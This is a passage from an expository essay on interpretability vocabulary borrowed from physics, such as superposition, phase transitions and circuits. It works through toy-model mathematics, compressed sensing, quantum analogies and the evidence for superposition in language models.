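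One of these infinite limits already saves money when engineers choose the step size η for gradient descent. If η is too small, training is slow, and if it is too large, the loss grows out of control. Under the usual setup, the best η changes with the network's width, the number of units in a layer. Engineers would therefore have to search for it again at every size, which is very expensive for the largest models. Theorists wrote η as η₀ × widthᶜ, treated other settings in the same way, and asked what each choice of powers would do at infinite width. They found that under every workable choice, the network's features either stay fixed during training or change. Most tasks require a network to learn features, so theorists could pick the powers that let features change. With those powers, the best η₀ stays nearly constant as networks get wider, so engineers can find it on a small network and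 reuse it on a large one. Simon and colleagues admit that the theory doesn't fully account for how well this works, because real networks are far from infinitely wide.

They also point to behavior that barely depends on details. Physicists call such behavior universal when very different materials share it, and take it as a sign that a simple explanation exists. Similarly, when researchers gave the same random noise to image generators of quite different designs, the pictures came out nearly identical.

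Simon and colleagues call mechanistic interpretability the biology of deep learning, learning mechanics its physics, and the study of a model's personality and goals its psychology. They place interpretability outside physics because features and circuits have to do with meaning, which is hard to describe mathematically. As an example, they point to the difficulty of writing a formula that tells dogs from cats by their pixels. People who look for features often assume that features are directions, that each one has a location in the network, that few are active at once, and that complicated ones consist of simpler ones. Simon and colleagues suggest that a theory of learning could give interpretability firmer foundations by working out when these assumptions hold.

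PIRAMID, a research division that the organization Principles of Intelligence announced in July 2026, applies physics to interpretability itself. Its founders note that a network begins with random weights and learns from a random sample of data, and that the tools for looking inside it add noise. Anyone who calls a structure a circuit has therefore decided, perhaps without noticing, that this structure is signal and the rest is noise. Statistical physics is the standard theory of such fluctuations. The founders conclude that methods that can't account for randomness are unlikely to give faithful explanations, however well they score on benchmarks. By "faithful" they mean that an explanation follows the mechanism the network uses and doesn't just match its behavior.

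At PIRAMID, Dmitry Vaintrob's team works on theory, Andrew Mack's team builds tools, and Ari Brill's team makes artificial datasets with a known structure. Some of these datasets are based on percolation, the physics of how fluid gets through porous rock. In the simplest percolation model, each site on a grid is open or blocked at random. At a certain proportion of open sites, a path first appears across the whole grid. The connected clusters then come in every size, and their numbers follow a power law, as many quantities in real data do. Since the team knows where the clusters are, it can check whether an interpretability tool finds them. PIRAMID's founders hoped to show within months that a statistic from their theory could predict a change in what a real model can do, but their announcement is not evidence that they are right. Although they are enthusiastic about physics, they are not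 attached to interpretability's existing vocabulary. The theory team does not treat neurons, circuits or the features from sparse autoencoders (second networks that rewrite activations as sums of a few learned directions) as the basic units, and hopes to derive better ones.

Ziming Liu (2026), in *What's the difference*, wants to use the methods of physics without accepting the full analogy. Physicists must infer nature's laws from outside and can't be sure they have found the smallest particles, whereas researchers who train a network wrote its laws and can record every weight at every step. Liu concludes that small-scale mechanisms must, in principle, explain everything a network does on a large scale. He dislikes the word "emergence" because it suggests a mystery, though Ganguli, who also recommends physics, uses it freely. Liu mainly wants to borrow the habit of carefully recording phenomena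 in tiny networks before trying to explain them. He calls this "physics of AI" and distinguishes it from interpretability, which some people regard as storytelling. The obvious objection is that what happens in a tiny network may vanish in a large one. Liu's reply, which he calls a bet, is that some phenomena will shrink with size but others will grow or turn into something else.

Everyone in this camp has to decide what to average. Ganguli borrows a test from the physicist Richard Feynman, who held that people understand a system when they can say something about the solutions to its equations without solving them. Ganguli expects researchers to reach that point with AI through a series of approximations, each simpler and less accurate than the last, a method physicists call coarse-graining. Physicists know which coarse quantities to keep for a gas, such as pressure and temperature, but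 nobody has an equivalent list for a language model. Gas molecules are also interchangeable, whereas training fits each weight to the others, so averaging may discard the details that interpretability researchers want. Physicists have theories of disordered magnets, where the connections can all differ, but those theories assume that the connections are random in some known way. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that training data have structure that nobody can yet write down.

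### The words are working names

Other researchers need much less from physics. When they find something new, they have to name it, usually before anyone knows what it is. The philosopher Richard Boyd gave a well-known defense of this practice in his 1979 essay "Metaphor and Theory Change". He observed that some scientific metaphors only help with teaching. A physicist who describes the atom as a miniature solar system can use equations instead. Boyd was more interested in what he called theory-constitutive metaphors, which scientists can't drop because they don't yet have another way to state the theory. His examples came from psychologists who had begun to describe thought as information processing and some abilities as preprogrammed.

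Boyd argued that a vague term can be useful because people can refer to something without defining it. They talked about water for thousands of years before anyone knew it was H₂O, and the discovery corrected their beliefs without changing what the word referred to. A metaphor from a better-understood field gives scientists a way to start thinking about a new subject and suggests possible similarities to investigate. Boyd expected them to keep investigating, and he thought a metaphor succeeded only if it turned out to refer to something real. Thomas Kuhn, who replied to him in the same volume, agreed that metaphor was important but doubted that the world is already divided into kinds for us to name.

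Boyd wrote decades before the field of interpretability was named. The closest thing to his position within the field concerns "feature", a word that doesn't come from physics. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions and weren't happy with any of them. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, which wouldn't distinguish a dog detector from an arbitrary jumble. The second includes only properties that people understand, but a network that predicts protein shapes may rely on chemistry that nobody has discovered yet. They settled on the third, which includes properties that have a dedicated neuron in a large enough network, though they admitted it was slightly circular. They also warned against committing to a definition too early, and cited a book by the philosopher Imre Lakatos.

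The book *Proofs and Refutations* follows a theorem about solids with flat faces. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. Mathematicians thought this sum was 2 for every such solid until someone tried a picture frame. A frame with mitered joints has 16 corners, 32 edges and 16 faces, so the sum is 0. Some mathematicians protected the theorem by ruling that a picture frame was not a proper polyhedron. Others kept the definition open and found that the sum depends on the number of holes through the solid, a result that helped start topology.

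"Superposition" has the same problem as "feature", because Elhage and colleagues use it to mean that there are more features than dimensions. A layer might have two dimensions, one for French text and one for legal text, with a French contract activating both. This layer has two features and no superposition, unless "French legal text" counts as a feature in its own right. In that case the layer has three features, and therefore superposition, without any change to the network.

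Defenders of working names can point out that physicists also borrow words. The "color" of a quark is a kind of charge, and nobody thinks quarks look red. The comparison is only partly fair, because "phase transition", unlike everyday color, comes with many theorems that a reader might carry over to neural networks.

Another argument is that new ideas need new words to protect them. *wishful mnemonics* (2023) quotes the AI researcher Philip Agre, who observes that a new technical method rarely works alone. People have to combine it with existing methods, which may pull it back toward "the traditional ways of talking". A distinctive name could help it resist that pull. But Agre also wanted researchers to distinguish useful innovations that don't look new from useless ones with an attractive story, and a distinctive name does much to make a story attractive.

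Boyd's defense is weaker for the physics words than it first appears, because it covers only terms that have no substitute. "Feature" may be one of those, but "circuit" can be replaced by "subgraph", and "superposition" can be defined in one line once "feature" is defined. Researchers could give up either word and lose little except convenience, much as physicists could stop describing the atom as a miniature solar system. Boyd also sets no deadline for turning a working name into a theory. Elhage and colleagues published in 2022, and in 2026 Simon and colleagues still listed the formal definition of a feature among their open problems. Defining the polyhedron, though, took more than a century.

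### The words mislead

McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, criticized the names his colleagues gave to parts of their programs. A researcher who hopes to write a program that understands stories might call its main loop UNDERSTAND. The name is no evidence that the loop understands anything, and it makes it easy to forget to ask whether it does. McDermott called such names "wishful mnemonics". He recommended calling the loop G0034 instead, and then trying to convince people that G0034 understood. One of his examples was the General Problem Solver, a puzzle-solving program of the 1950s. He thought that naming it "Local-Feature-Guided Network Searcher" would have prevented a lot of unnecessary excitement.

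McDermott was writing about AI in general, and he criticized words that made programs sound like minds. "Phase transition" makes a researcher's work sound more impressive in a different way, by making a bend in a graph sound like a law of nature. The same remedy would apply. McDermott didn't think the habit was unique to his field, and he said he believed other fields would turn out to have faults just as bad.

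Shannon's complaint in "The Bandwagon" is closer to the present case, because one of the words that worried him was "entropy". He expected some applications of information theory to other fields to succeed, but insisted that establishing one was "not a trivial matter of translating words to a new domain". It required the slow work of forming and testing hypotheses. For example, a theorem about decoders can't show whether a human being sometimes behaves like an ideal decoder, so that has to be tested by experiment. Similarly, a proof that an infinite magnet has a phase transition can't show that a particular network has one.

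In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, the machine learning researchers Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) classified the ways their field misuses language. They objected to new terms whose everyday meaning implies a claim that the paper never defends. As *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* (2020) summarizes the point, "reading comprehension" can come to mean a score on a particular dataset, which conceals how little progress there has been on the original problem. They also objected to overloading, in which an established technical term acquires a second technical meaning. One of their examples is "deconvolution", which to an astronomer means reversing a convolution, as when software sharpens a blurred telescope image. In deep learning, it came to mean an operation that typically enlarges an image without reversing anything, so a reader who knows only the astronomer's meaning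 will misread the term without noticing.

Overloading also helps to produce what Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, called suitcase words, which carry several meanings. Lipton and Steinhardt's example is "generalization", which can mean success on new examples from the same source as the training data, or success in quite different circumstances. They accept that suitcase words are useful in conversation and for expressing aspirations, but think they cause confusion in technical arguments. They don't discuss the physics words, but "phase transition" fits their description. It can mean a singularity in the free energy, a steep drop in the loss during one training run, or a switch in which weights are most probable as data accumulate.

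Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, object to the use of ordinary human words in interpretability. In 2017 OpenAI described a "sentiment neuron", a single unit whose activation matched fairly well whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues think that whatever the unit responds to probably differs from human sentiment in systematic ways, and that the familiar label discourages people from finding out how. They would write sentiment with a subscript M, for "machine", as a reminder of the difference. They also want words for concepts that machines have and people lack. When the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, its 37th move in the second game astonished experts, and nobody has yet identified the general idea behind it, if there was one.

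Hewitt and colleagues intend their new words for models as well as people. They add an invented word to a model's vocabulary and use examples of preferred answers to adjust only the vector that stands for it, leaving the existing weights unchanged. One such word controls the length of the model's answers, and another makes them more varied. A third captures the model's own concept of a good answer, so that people can study it. This shows that a model can use new words, but Hewitt and colleagues don't test their claim that new words make researchers less prone to see what they hope to see. New words also lack the useful hints that borrowed words can give. If Olah and colleagues had called superposition G0034, the name wouldn't have brought waves to mind, but it also wouldn't have hinted that feature vectors add.

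In *Reify This*, Weatherby, Shoemaker and Recht (2026) make the harsher charge that interpretability mistakes abstractions for things. They compare it to the early study of IQ. Psychologists used factor analysis, a method that condenses many correlated scores into a few underlying variables, and some concluded that the main variable was a real object called intelligence. The paleontologist Stephen Jay Gould objected that any set of variables will yield such factors. Weatherby and colleagues suggest trying the method on oak trees, boat speeds and cat whiskers. They think "internal representations" may be artifacts of the same kind, and note that laboratories disagree on what these are and how to find them.

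The comparison leaves out that interpretability researchers can turn up a feature, whereas a psychologist couldn't turn up a student's intelligence factor. According to "The new biologists", an article in MIT Technology Review's *10 Breakthrough Technologies* (2026), Anthropic researchers did this in 2024 with a part of a Claude model associated with the Golden Gate Bridge. The model then brought the bridge into almost every answer, and even claimed to be the bridge. This is good evidence that the researchers had found something with real effects, but weaker evidence that it was a natural unit of the model's computation. A milder form of the criticism therefore still holds, because nouns such as "feature" and "circuit" suggest objects with definite boundaries, and one successful edit doesn't show where those boundaries are.

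In the same article, Joshua Batson, a research scientist at Anthropic, describes tracing activations through a model as "very much a biological type of analysis" and adds, "It's not like math or physics." Weatherby and colleagues quote a similar remark by Olah, that the elegance of machine learning is that of biology and not that of mathematics or physics. Batson is talking about methods and doesn't object to any of the four words. His remark conflicts with PIRAMID's program, which depends on bringing physics into this kind of work, but Simon and colleagues could accept it. Batson also borrows words from biology when he says that models are grown or evolved, and McDermott would presumably ask what "grown" adds to "trained".

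### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement goes away when people discuss one word at a time. Someone can consistently believe that statistical physics will explain training, use "circuit" as a handy label, and dislike "phase transition". The views do conflict over whether a borrowed word has to bring its equations with it. People who think the physics applies must hold that at least some of the equations carry over. For those who want only working names, this doesn't matter as long as each author defines the word. Critics suspect that the words usually bring the prestige of the equations without the equations themselves. Successes for the methods of physics don't automatically justify the words. For example, the step-size result is an excellent piece of physics-style reasoning that uses an infinite limit, but it doesn't need any of the four borrowed terms.

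A borrowed word can also be judged by whether using it adds a testable prediction to a plain description. "The loss fell steeply between steps 1,000 and 1,200" fully describes what a graph shows. Calling the fall a phase transition adds to that only if the term is meant in the strict sense, which implies that the fall will sharpen as the network grows. Boyd would answer that a metaphor can also be worth having for the questions it prompts, and that this value has to be judged by the research people went on to do.

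The critics also assume that readers draw false conclusions, but there is little evidence for this. McDermott, Shannon, and Lipton and Steinhardt give examples and arguments, but they didn't measure what readers came to believe. An experiment would be easy to run. Half the participants would read that a network "holds features in superposition" and half that it "represents more features than it has dimensions". Both groups would then say whether the network relies on quantum effects and whether inspecting it would change its state. Gentner's work on analogy suggests that the results would depend on expertise. An interpretability researcher knows the technical definition and would probably answer both questions correctly under either wording, but someone who has seen "superposition" only in articles about quantum computers might not.

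## Does superposition in a network share the mathematics of superposition in physics?

When a network holds features in superposition, they add roughly as waves do. Ripples on a pond pass through each other unchanged, but features that share too few dimensions interfere with each other's readouts, and a network can separate them again only if few are active at once. The mathematics for this problem comes from compressed sensing rather than the theory of waves.

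### A network small enough to check

Nobody knows for certain which features a language model represents, so Elhage and colleagues built a toy model in which they chose the features themselves. Its input, x, is a list of n numbers, one for each feature. Most are zero, meaning that the feature is absent, and the rest take random values between 0 and 1. The network has to pass this list through a layer with only m dimensions and then restore it:

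h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

W is a grid of weights whose columns, w₁, w₂ and so on, are the directions of the features. The activation vector h is x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + …, the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by that feature's value. Multiplying h by Wᵀ (W with its rows and columns swapped) measures how far h points along each direction. The bias b then shifts each result by a constant, and ReLU turns negative results into zero. Training adjusts W and b to bring the output x′ close to the input x.

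The network can restore a feature only if the feature has a direction, so each extra direction lowers the loss. But once there are more directions than dimensions, they can't all be at right angles, and an active feature leaks into the readouts of others. This interference raises the loss. Without the ReLU, it always raises the loss more than an extra feature lowers it, so the network represents only the m most important features. With the ReLU, the number of features represented depends on their sparsity, or how rarely they are active. In an experiment with 20 features and five dimensions, the network represented only five features when all 20 were always active, and more as the features became rarer.

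*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory and its applications, works through the smallest case, in which two features share one dimension and point in opposite directions. Each feature is either on (1) or off (0), and the value along the shared dimension, h, is the first feature minus the second. If only the first is on, h is 1, and if only the second is on, h is −1. ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h) give the right values for the two features unless both are on, because h is then 0, as it is when both are off.

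If each feature is on with probability p, independently of the other, sharing the dimension gives an average squared error of 2p². A network that stores one feature perfectly and always outputs zero for the other has an average squared error of p. When features are on 5 percent of the time, sharing gives an error of 0.005 and dropping a feature gives 0.05. This result depends on the bend in ReLU, because the best purely linear readout accounts for only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are.

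### Shapes borrowed from chemistry and physics

Elhage and colleagues next trained a 30-dimensional version of the toy model on 400 equally important features, and varied how rare the features were. The number of dimensions per represented feature stayed at 1/2 over a wide range of rarity, rather than falling smoothly as the features became rarer. At 1/2, the 30 dimensions hold 60 features in 30 opposite pairs, and the network does not represent the other 340.

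They then worked out what fraction of a dimension each feature received:

Dᵢ = |wᵢ|² / Σⱼ (ŵᵢ · wⱼ)²

Here ŵᵢ is wᵢ rescaled to length 1, and the sum runs over all features, including i itself. A feature at right angles to all the others gets a whole dimension. Each feature in an opposite pair gets 1/(1 + 1), or 1/2. In a regular pentagon, the squared overlaps add to 2.5, so each of the five features gets 2/5. The trained features clustered at these values and a few others, including 3/4 for the corners of a tetrahedron, 2/3 for a triangle and 3/8 for a square antiprism, which is a cube with its top face twisted by 45 degrees. Each fraction is the number of dimensions a shape occupies divided by the number of features in it.

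Some of these shapes are solutions to a problem that the physicist J. J. Thomson posed in 1904. He wanted to know how electrons would settle on the surface of a sphere if they only repelled each other. Four electrons form a tetrahedron, and eight form a square antiprism rather than a cube. Elhage and colleagues showed that the toy model solves a generalized version of this problem when one feature is active at a time, the bias is zero, and every represented feature has equal importance and a direction of length 1. Training can then lower the loss only by spreading points over a sphere to reduce a sum over pairs of points.

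The formula for the sum is different in each case, though. The energy of two charges is proportional to 1 divided by the distance between them, so they always move to opposite points. The loss for two features at an angle θ is proportional to max(0, cos θ)², which is zero at 90 degrees and beyond. Features stop repelling each other at a right angle, so an arrangement that is best for charges need not be the only good one for features. The Thomson problem is therefore a partial match. It suggested which shapes to look for, but a theorem about charges needs a new proof before it applies to features.

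The comparison with the fractional quantum Hall effect is much looser, and Elhage and colleagues wrote that their graph only "very vaguely resembles" it. To see the effect, physicists cool a thin layer of electrons to near absolute zero in a strong magnetic field and pass a current through it. As they raise the field, the ratio of the sideways voltage to the current climbs in steps, and the flat parts correspond to fractions such as 1/3 and 2/5. The toy model's curve also has flat parts at fractions, but the main one is at 1/2, where a simple layer of electrons has no step. No equation connects the two graphs, so in Gentner's terms they share an attribute but no relations.

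The shapes may also be peculiar to the toy model, as Elhage and colleagues suspected, and later work supports this. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) found the pentagon's angles again when features were active a quarter of the time. When features were active one time in a thousand, they found no clean geometry, only an upper limit on how much any two directions overlapped. According to Shi and colleagues, a different training objective tends to produce large blocks of features rather than small polyhedra, and features that often occur together can form clusters and rings.

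### Five features in a plane

The pentagon is still a useful example because its arithmetic is easy to check. It consists of five vectors of length 1 in a plane, 72 degrees apart. The overlap between two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, 0.309 for neighbors and −0.809 for the others. A bias of −0.309 is just enough to cancel the overlap between neighbors. The table gives the readouts for three inputs, first as Wᵀh and then after the bias and ReLU.

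| Active features | Stage | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wᵀh | 1 | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.809 | 0.309 |
| 1 | output | 0.691 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | Wᵀh | 1.309 | 1.309 | −0.5 | −1.618 | −0.5 |
| 1 and 2 | output | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | Wᵀh | 0.191 | 0.618 | 0.191 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 and 3 | output | 0 | 0.309 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Feature 1 alone comes out too small, at 0.691, but no other feature appears. Training can correct the size by making the directions longer. With a length of about 1.203 and a bias of −0.447, feature 1 alone reads out as 1. In the table, the neighboring features 1 and 2 come out correctly when both are active. But when features 1 and 3 are active together, both vanish, and feature 2 appears although it is absent.

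A better readout wouldn't help, because different inputs can produce the same activation vector. The sum w₁ + w₃ points along w₂ and has length 0.618, so features 1 and 3 at full strength produce the same vector as feature 2 at 0.618. A decoder can only choose the likelier explanation, and if features are rare, one active feature is much likelier than two. When each is active one time in 20, exactly one feature is active in about 20 percent of inputs, while an ambiguous pair like 1 and 3 occurs in about 1 percent.

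### Where the wave comparison stops

The toy model's encoding obeys the superposition principle exactly, because W(x + y) = Wx + Wy, and doubling x doubles h. A working network has many nonlinear functions, such as ReLUs, between its input and any given layer, so the principle may not hold there and has to be tested. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) tested it on an image network in *From superposition to sparse codes*. They cite a dictionary of physics for the principle, so their link to physics is deliberate.

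Klindt and colleagues used GPT-4 to make pictures of an elephant, a pink ball and the two together. They added the network's activation vectors for the first two pictures and compared the sum with its vector for the third. Over ten such sets, the sum matched the combined picture's vector significantly better than the vectors for the two single pictures matched each other. Adding the raw pixels gave no such result. This test is easy to pass, however, because a network that registered only the elephant in the combined picture would pass it too. Klindt and colleagues also point out that addition can't represent which color belongs to which shape: the vectors for "blue," "triangle," "red" and "square" have the same sum whether the triangle is the blue shape or the red one.

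Interpretability researchers use "superposition" to mean that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, not just that its features add. If a layer has a dimension for every feature and all the feature directions are at right angles, its features add exactly as waves do, but Elhage and colleagues would say that it has no superposition. Klindt and colleagues noticed this discrepancy and wrote a definition that requires both a linear encoding and at least some overlapping directions.

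Physicists and engineers often work with sums that are easy to separate. A radio antenna receives every station's signal at once, and a tuner can pick out one with a linear filter because waves of different frequencies are mathematically at right angles. Compressed sensing, which hospitals use to shorten MRI scans, deals with sums whose parts are not at right angles and so are harder to separate. It can recover a list of n numbers, all but k of them zero, from measurements that are each a weighted sum of the entries. In 2006 David Donoho, and separately Emmanuel Candès, Justin Romberg and Terence Tao, showed that roughly k log(n/k) measurements are enough, up to a constant factor, if the weights are suitably random. For 10,000 features with 50 active, k log(n/k) is about 265.

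The recovery step in compressed sensing is nonlinear. One common method picks, from all the lists that could have produced the measurements, the one whose entries have the smallest sum of absolute values, which tends to have many zeros. The recovery method greatly affects how wide a layer must be. Shi and colleagues report that a single linear readout that works for every combination of k active features requires a width that grows almost as fast as k². For methods that search for sparse lists, a width that grows in proportion to k, apart from logarithmic factors, can suffice.

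The toy model's readout, one weighted sum per feature followed by ReLU, is less powerful than these search methods. A limit on what those methods can recover is therefore also a limit on the toy model, and Elhage and colleagues used one such limit to estimate how many features fit. If each feature is active one time in a thousand, their formula gives about 145 features per dimension, up to a constant factor. This is far fewer than the exponentially many nearly perpendicular directions mentioned in *Zoom In*, because the small overlaps between directions add up when many features are active at once.

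Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, arrived at the compressed-sensing formula differently, by asking when representing a feature lowers a network's loss. Dropping a feature adds the same loss at any width m. Representing it adds less loss as the layer gets wider, because the average squared overlap between random directions is about 1/m. The two losses become comparable when m is proportional to k log(n/k), where k is now the average number of active features. In trained toy models with 10,000 features, the critical width followed this rule. Narrower networks left some features without a direction, even though all the features were alike, while wider ones represented every feature.

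Guo and colleagues' calculation uses methods from physics. It treats interference as random noise, replaces it with an average and lets the sizes go to infinity, much as physicists do for magnets. These methods come from the statistical physics of many interacting parts, and the superposition principle contributes only the first step. Network superposition therefore only partly matches the superposition of waves. The same equation describes how features combine in the layer, but the theory of how to recover them comes from elsewhere.

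### Quantum superposition and polysemantic neurons

A quantum state is also a vector, and quantum states can be added, so the comparison with quantum mechanics is understandable. The difference is in what happens when the vector is read. In the pentagon, if feature 1 is active, the readout along direction 2 is always cos 72°, or about 0.309. If a photon polarized along direction 1 meets a polarizing filter tilted 72° away, it passes with probability cos² 72°, or about 0.095, by the Born rule, which squares amplitudes to get probabilities. A photon that passes keeps no trace of its earlier polarization.

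Reading an activation vector doesn't change it, so a researcher can read h along all five directions, save it and read it again later. Researchers also routinely copy activation vectors, whereas quantum mechanics rules out any device that copies an unknown state.

In the toy model, w and −w can stand for two different features, and training produced this arrangement most readily. In quantum mechanics, however, a state vector and its negative describe the same physical state, because every probability calculated from them is the same, so a quantum system could not use the two vectors to represent different features. The mathematics that makes quantum superposition special does not carry over to networks, and the two kinds of superposition share only a name and the addition that also describes pond ripples. Shi and colleagues leave quantum superposition out of their survey, along with a theorem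 by the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov and a coding method from telecommunications that have the same name.

Quantum superposition resembles polysemanticity in a network, because both depend on the choice of axes. A diagonally polarized photon is in a superposition of horizontal and vertical polarization, but if we measure along the diagonals, it is simply in one of the two available states. Similarly, suppose that two neurons carry one feature each. If we rotate both feature directions by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features and so becomes polysemantic. The directions are still at right angles, so the features don't interfere, and the layer has no superposition in the sense that interpretability researchers use.

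People who work on interpretability sometimes treat polysemanticity and superposition as synonyms, but polysemanticity is an observation and superposition is one possible explanation for it. Shi and colleagues describe another. In some experiments, a layer had enough neurons to give every feature its own, but features still shared neurons because the random starting weights had happened to put them together. The distinction affects what researchers should do next, because the right rotation will separate features that are merely rotated, but no rotation can separate them if there are more features than dimensions.

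### Characters in superposition

Superposition has another meaning in writing about chatbots. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan et al., 2023) describes a chatbot as a simulator that keeps a set of possible characters, or "simulacra", in superposition. It compares this to the game of 20 questions. A human player thinks of an object and then answers questions about it, but a chatbot doesn't settle on an object at the start. Many objects are consistent with its answers so far, and each new answer rules some of them out. In the same way, a conversation narrows down which character the chatbot is playing without ever fixing it completely.

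Ordinary probability is enough to describe a language model that could be speaking as any of several characters. The model assigns probabilities to the possible next words, and we can treat these as an average over the characters, each weighted by how well it fits the conversation. The weights are never negative, so they can't cancel as amplitudes do. Physicists would call this a mixture, like a stream of photons in which half are vertically polarized and half horizontally. It isn't superposition in the network sense either, because Shanahan and colleagues say they don't mean to imply that the model represents the characters internally, "whether in superposition or otherwise."

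The narrowing looks a little like a quantum measurement, but it is reversible. Shanahan (2025) notes in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* that a user can rewind a conversation and run it again differently without destroying the branches already visited. This branching has also led some writers to compare chatbots to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a measurement occurs in some branch of reality. *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) attributes the comparison to AI specialists knowing more about physics than about narratology, the study of stories, which has long had its own theory of possible worlds.

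### The evidence in language models

The precise results on network superposition all come from toy models, where the features are known in advance. Papers disagree about how strong the evidence is in language models. *Representational Capacity* (2026) argues that sparse autoencoder studies provide direct evidence of superposition, because they find far more feature directions than a layer has dimensions. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) says that superposition in large language models "remains a hypothesis, not an established fact."

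The review's caution about the counting argument seems right. The builder of a sparse autoencoder chooses how many directions it has, so a large number of directions is weak evidence of how many features the model represents. Shi and colleagues also report that sparse autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting positions scored almost as well as fully trained ones on several common tests.

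Interference offers better evidence because it leads to testable predictions. If two layers each have more features than dimensions, the weights between those features have to share space too. Some of the apparent connections between features should then be noise, and the noise should differ between networks that started from different random weights. Olah, Turner and Conerly trained two toy models, each with 100 features in 20 dimensions, and compared their weights. The useful weights were clearly positive in both models, while the remaining weights in one model were unrelated to those in the other. Anthropic researchers had earlier seen a very similar pattern in small one-layer language models. Olah, Turner and Conerly call their results very preliminary, and the results do not extend to large models.

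Second, if interference is the main source of error, the loss should be inversely proportional to a network's width, because the average squared overlap is too. Shi and colleagues describe a study of publicly available language models in which the loss fell as width to the power −0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted −1. The study treated each word or word fragment as a feature and examined only the last stage of the network, which turns activations into predictions. The result fits the hypothesis but doesn't show that interference causes the loss.

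To save neurons throughout, a network would have to calculate with features that outnumber its neurons, as well as store them. Researchers call this computation in superposition, and theory suggests that it is much harder than storage. If only a few features are active at once, the number of on-off features that a layer can store grows exponentially with its width. But Shi and colleagues report that, for certain families of logical tasks, the number of new features that a network of fixed depth can compute grows no faster than about the square of its width.

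Elhage and colleagues showed that a toy network could use 40 neurons to approximate the absolute values of 100 sparse features. Computing each value separately takes two neurons per feature. In 2025 another group reported a network that appeared to apply ReLU to 100 features with only 50 neurons. Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced its success to a quirk of the design that mixed a little of the other features into each correct answer. Without the mixing, the network did no better than one that handled 50 features and ignored the rest.

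Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, then removed the quirk and changed the loss. Raising errors to the fourth power instead of squaring them penalizes a few large errors heavily, so ignoring half of the features no longer gives a low loss. Under this loss, the network assigned each feature to a group of five to seven neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. When the researchers moved one feature's activation pattern onto the neurons of another, the network's strongest output switched to the second feature in every pair they tested. The study shows that training can find such a solution in a small network if the loss requires it. Stefan Heimersheim co-wrote all three studies, so he was partly correcting his own earlier conclusion.

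Large models show hints of the same thing. A network that calculates with overcrowded features would need to stop interference from building up from layer to layer, and *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) mentions a study that disturbed the activations of large language models and found signs of error correction for individual features. But *The Ball and the Box* (2026) warns that several mechanisms are consistent with a layer much narrower than its number of features, and that a layer can have a tiny average error and still fail on most inputs. For large language models, then, the best-supported part of superposition is the adding of features, which is the part physicists would recognize. The evidence for overcrowding is suggestive, and the evidence for computation with overcrowded features is weaker.

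## Is a circuit in a network like an electrical circuit?

In interpretability, a "circuit" is the parts of a network that do something with features from earlier layers. It has little in common with an electrical circuit. It carries no current, nothing in it flows back to where it started, and researchers have to decide where it ends. It is closer to the Boolean circuit of computer science, a diagram of logical steps that doesn't have to be physically built.

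### From weights to attribution graphs

In 2020 Olah and colleagues defined a circuit as a subgraph of a neural network, in which the nodes are features and each edge joins two features in neighboring layers. If both features are single neurons, the edge is the weight between them. If they are directions n₁ and n₂ across many neurons, the edge is n₁Wn₂ᵀ, which measures how strongly the first direction feeds the second through the weights W. One circuit in InceptionV1 detects curves by combining cruder curve detectors from earlier in the network. Early detectors with a similar orientation have positive weights along the curve, and those with the opposite orientation have negative weights. The researchers then set all the weights of a curve-detecting circuit by hand, following their account of how it worked, and the resulting circuit behaved much like the original.

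Researchers loosened the definition of a circuit when they studied language models. Most of these models are transformers, whose attention heads copy information from one word's position to another's. Many researchers treated whole heads as nodes, although a head can do several unrelated jobs. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers now use "circuit" to mean many different things.

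An attribution graph is a version of a circuit whose nodes are features. To build one, researchers trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate a model's ordinary neurons with a very large set of features, few of them active at once. They draw a separate graph for each prompt, with a node for each active feature. The edge from one feature to another is the first feature's activation times the weight between them, so an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.5 give a contribution of 1. The contributions arriving at a feature add up to the total that determines whether it is active. For example, the model completed the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph had three main paths, one from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", through features that promote a word's first letter in the right position.

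Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph. Pruning typically removes nine nodes in ten, and the pruned graph explains about 20 percent less of the model's behavior. The researchers also hold fixed each head's attention pattern, which determines the positions it copies from, so the graph can miss the interesting step. When a model picked "1945" from a list of possible dates for the end of World War II, the graph showed it copying the letter beside the right answer, but not how it identified that answer. Four months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) added explanations of attention patterns to the graphs.

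### Current, feedback and fixed parts

Circuits in a network have no conserved quantity that corresponds to electric charge. The inputs to each feature in an attribution graph add up, much as currents do at a junction under Kirchhoff's rule, but the feature's activation isn't divided among its outgoing connections. Activations carry information, which a network can copy any number of times. For example, a feature with activation 3 and weights of 1 and 2 to two later features contributes 3 to one and 6 to the other, and adding a third connection wouldn't reduce either contribution.

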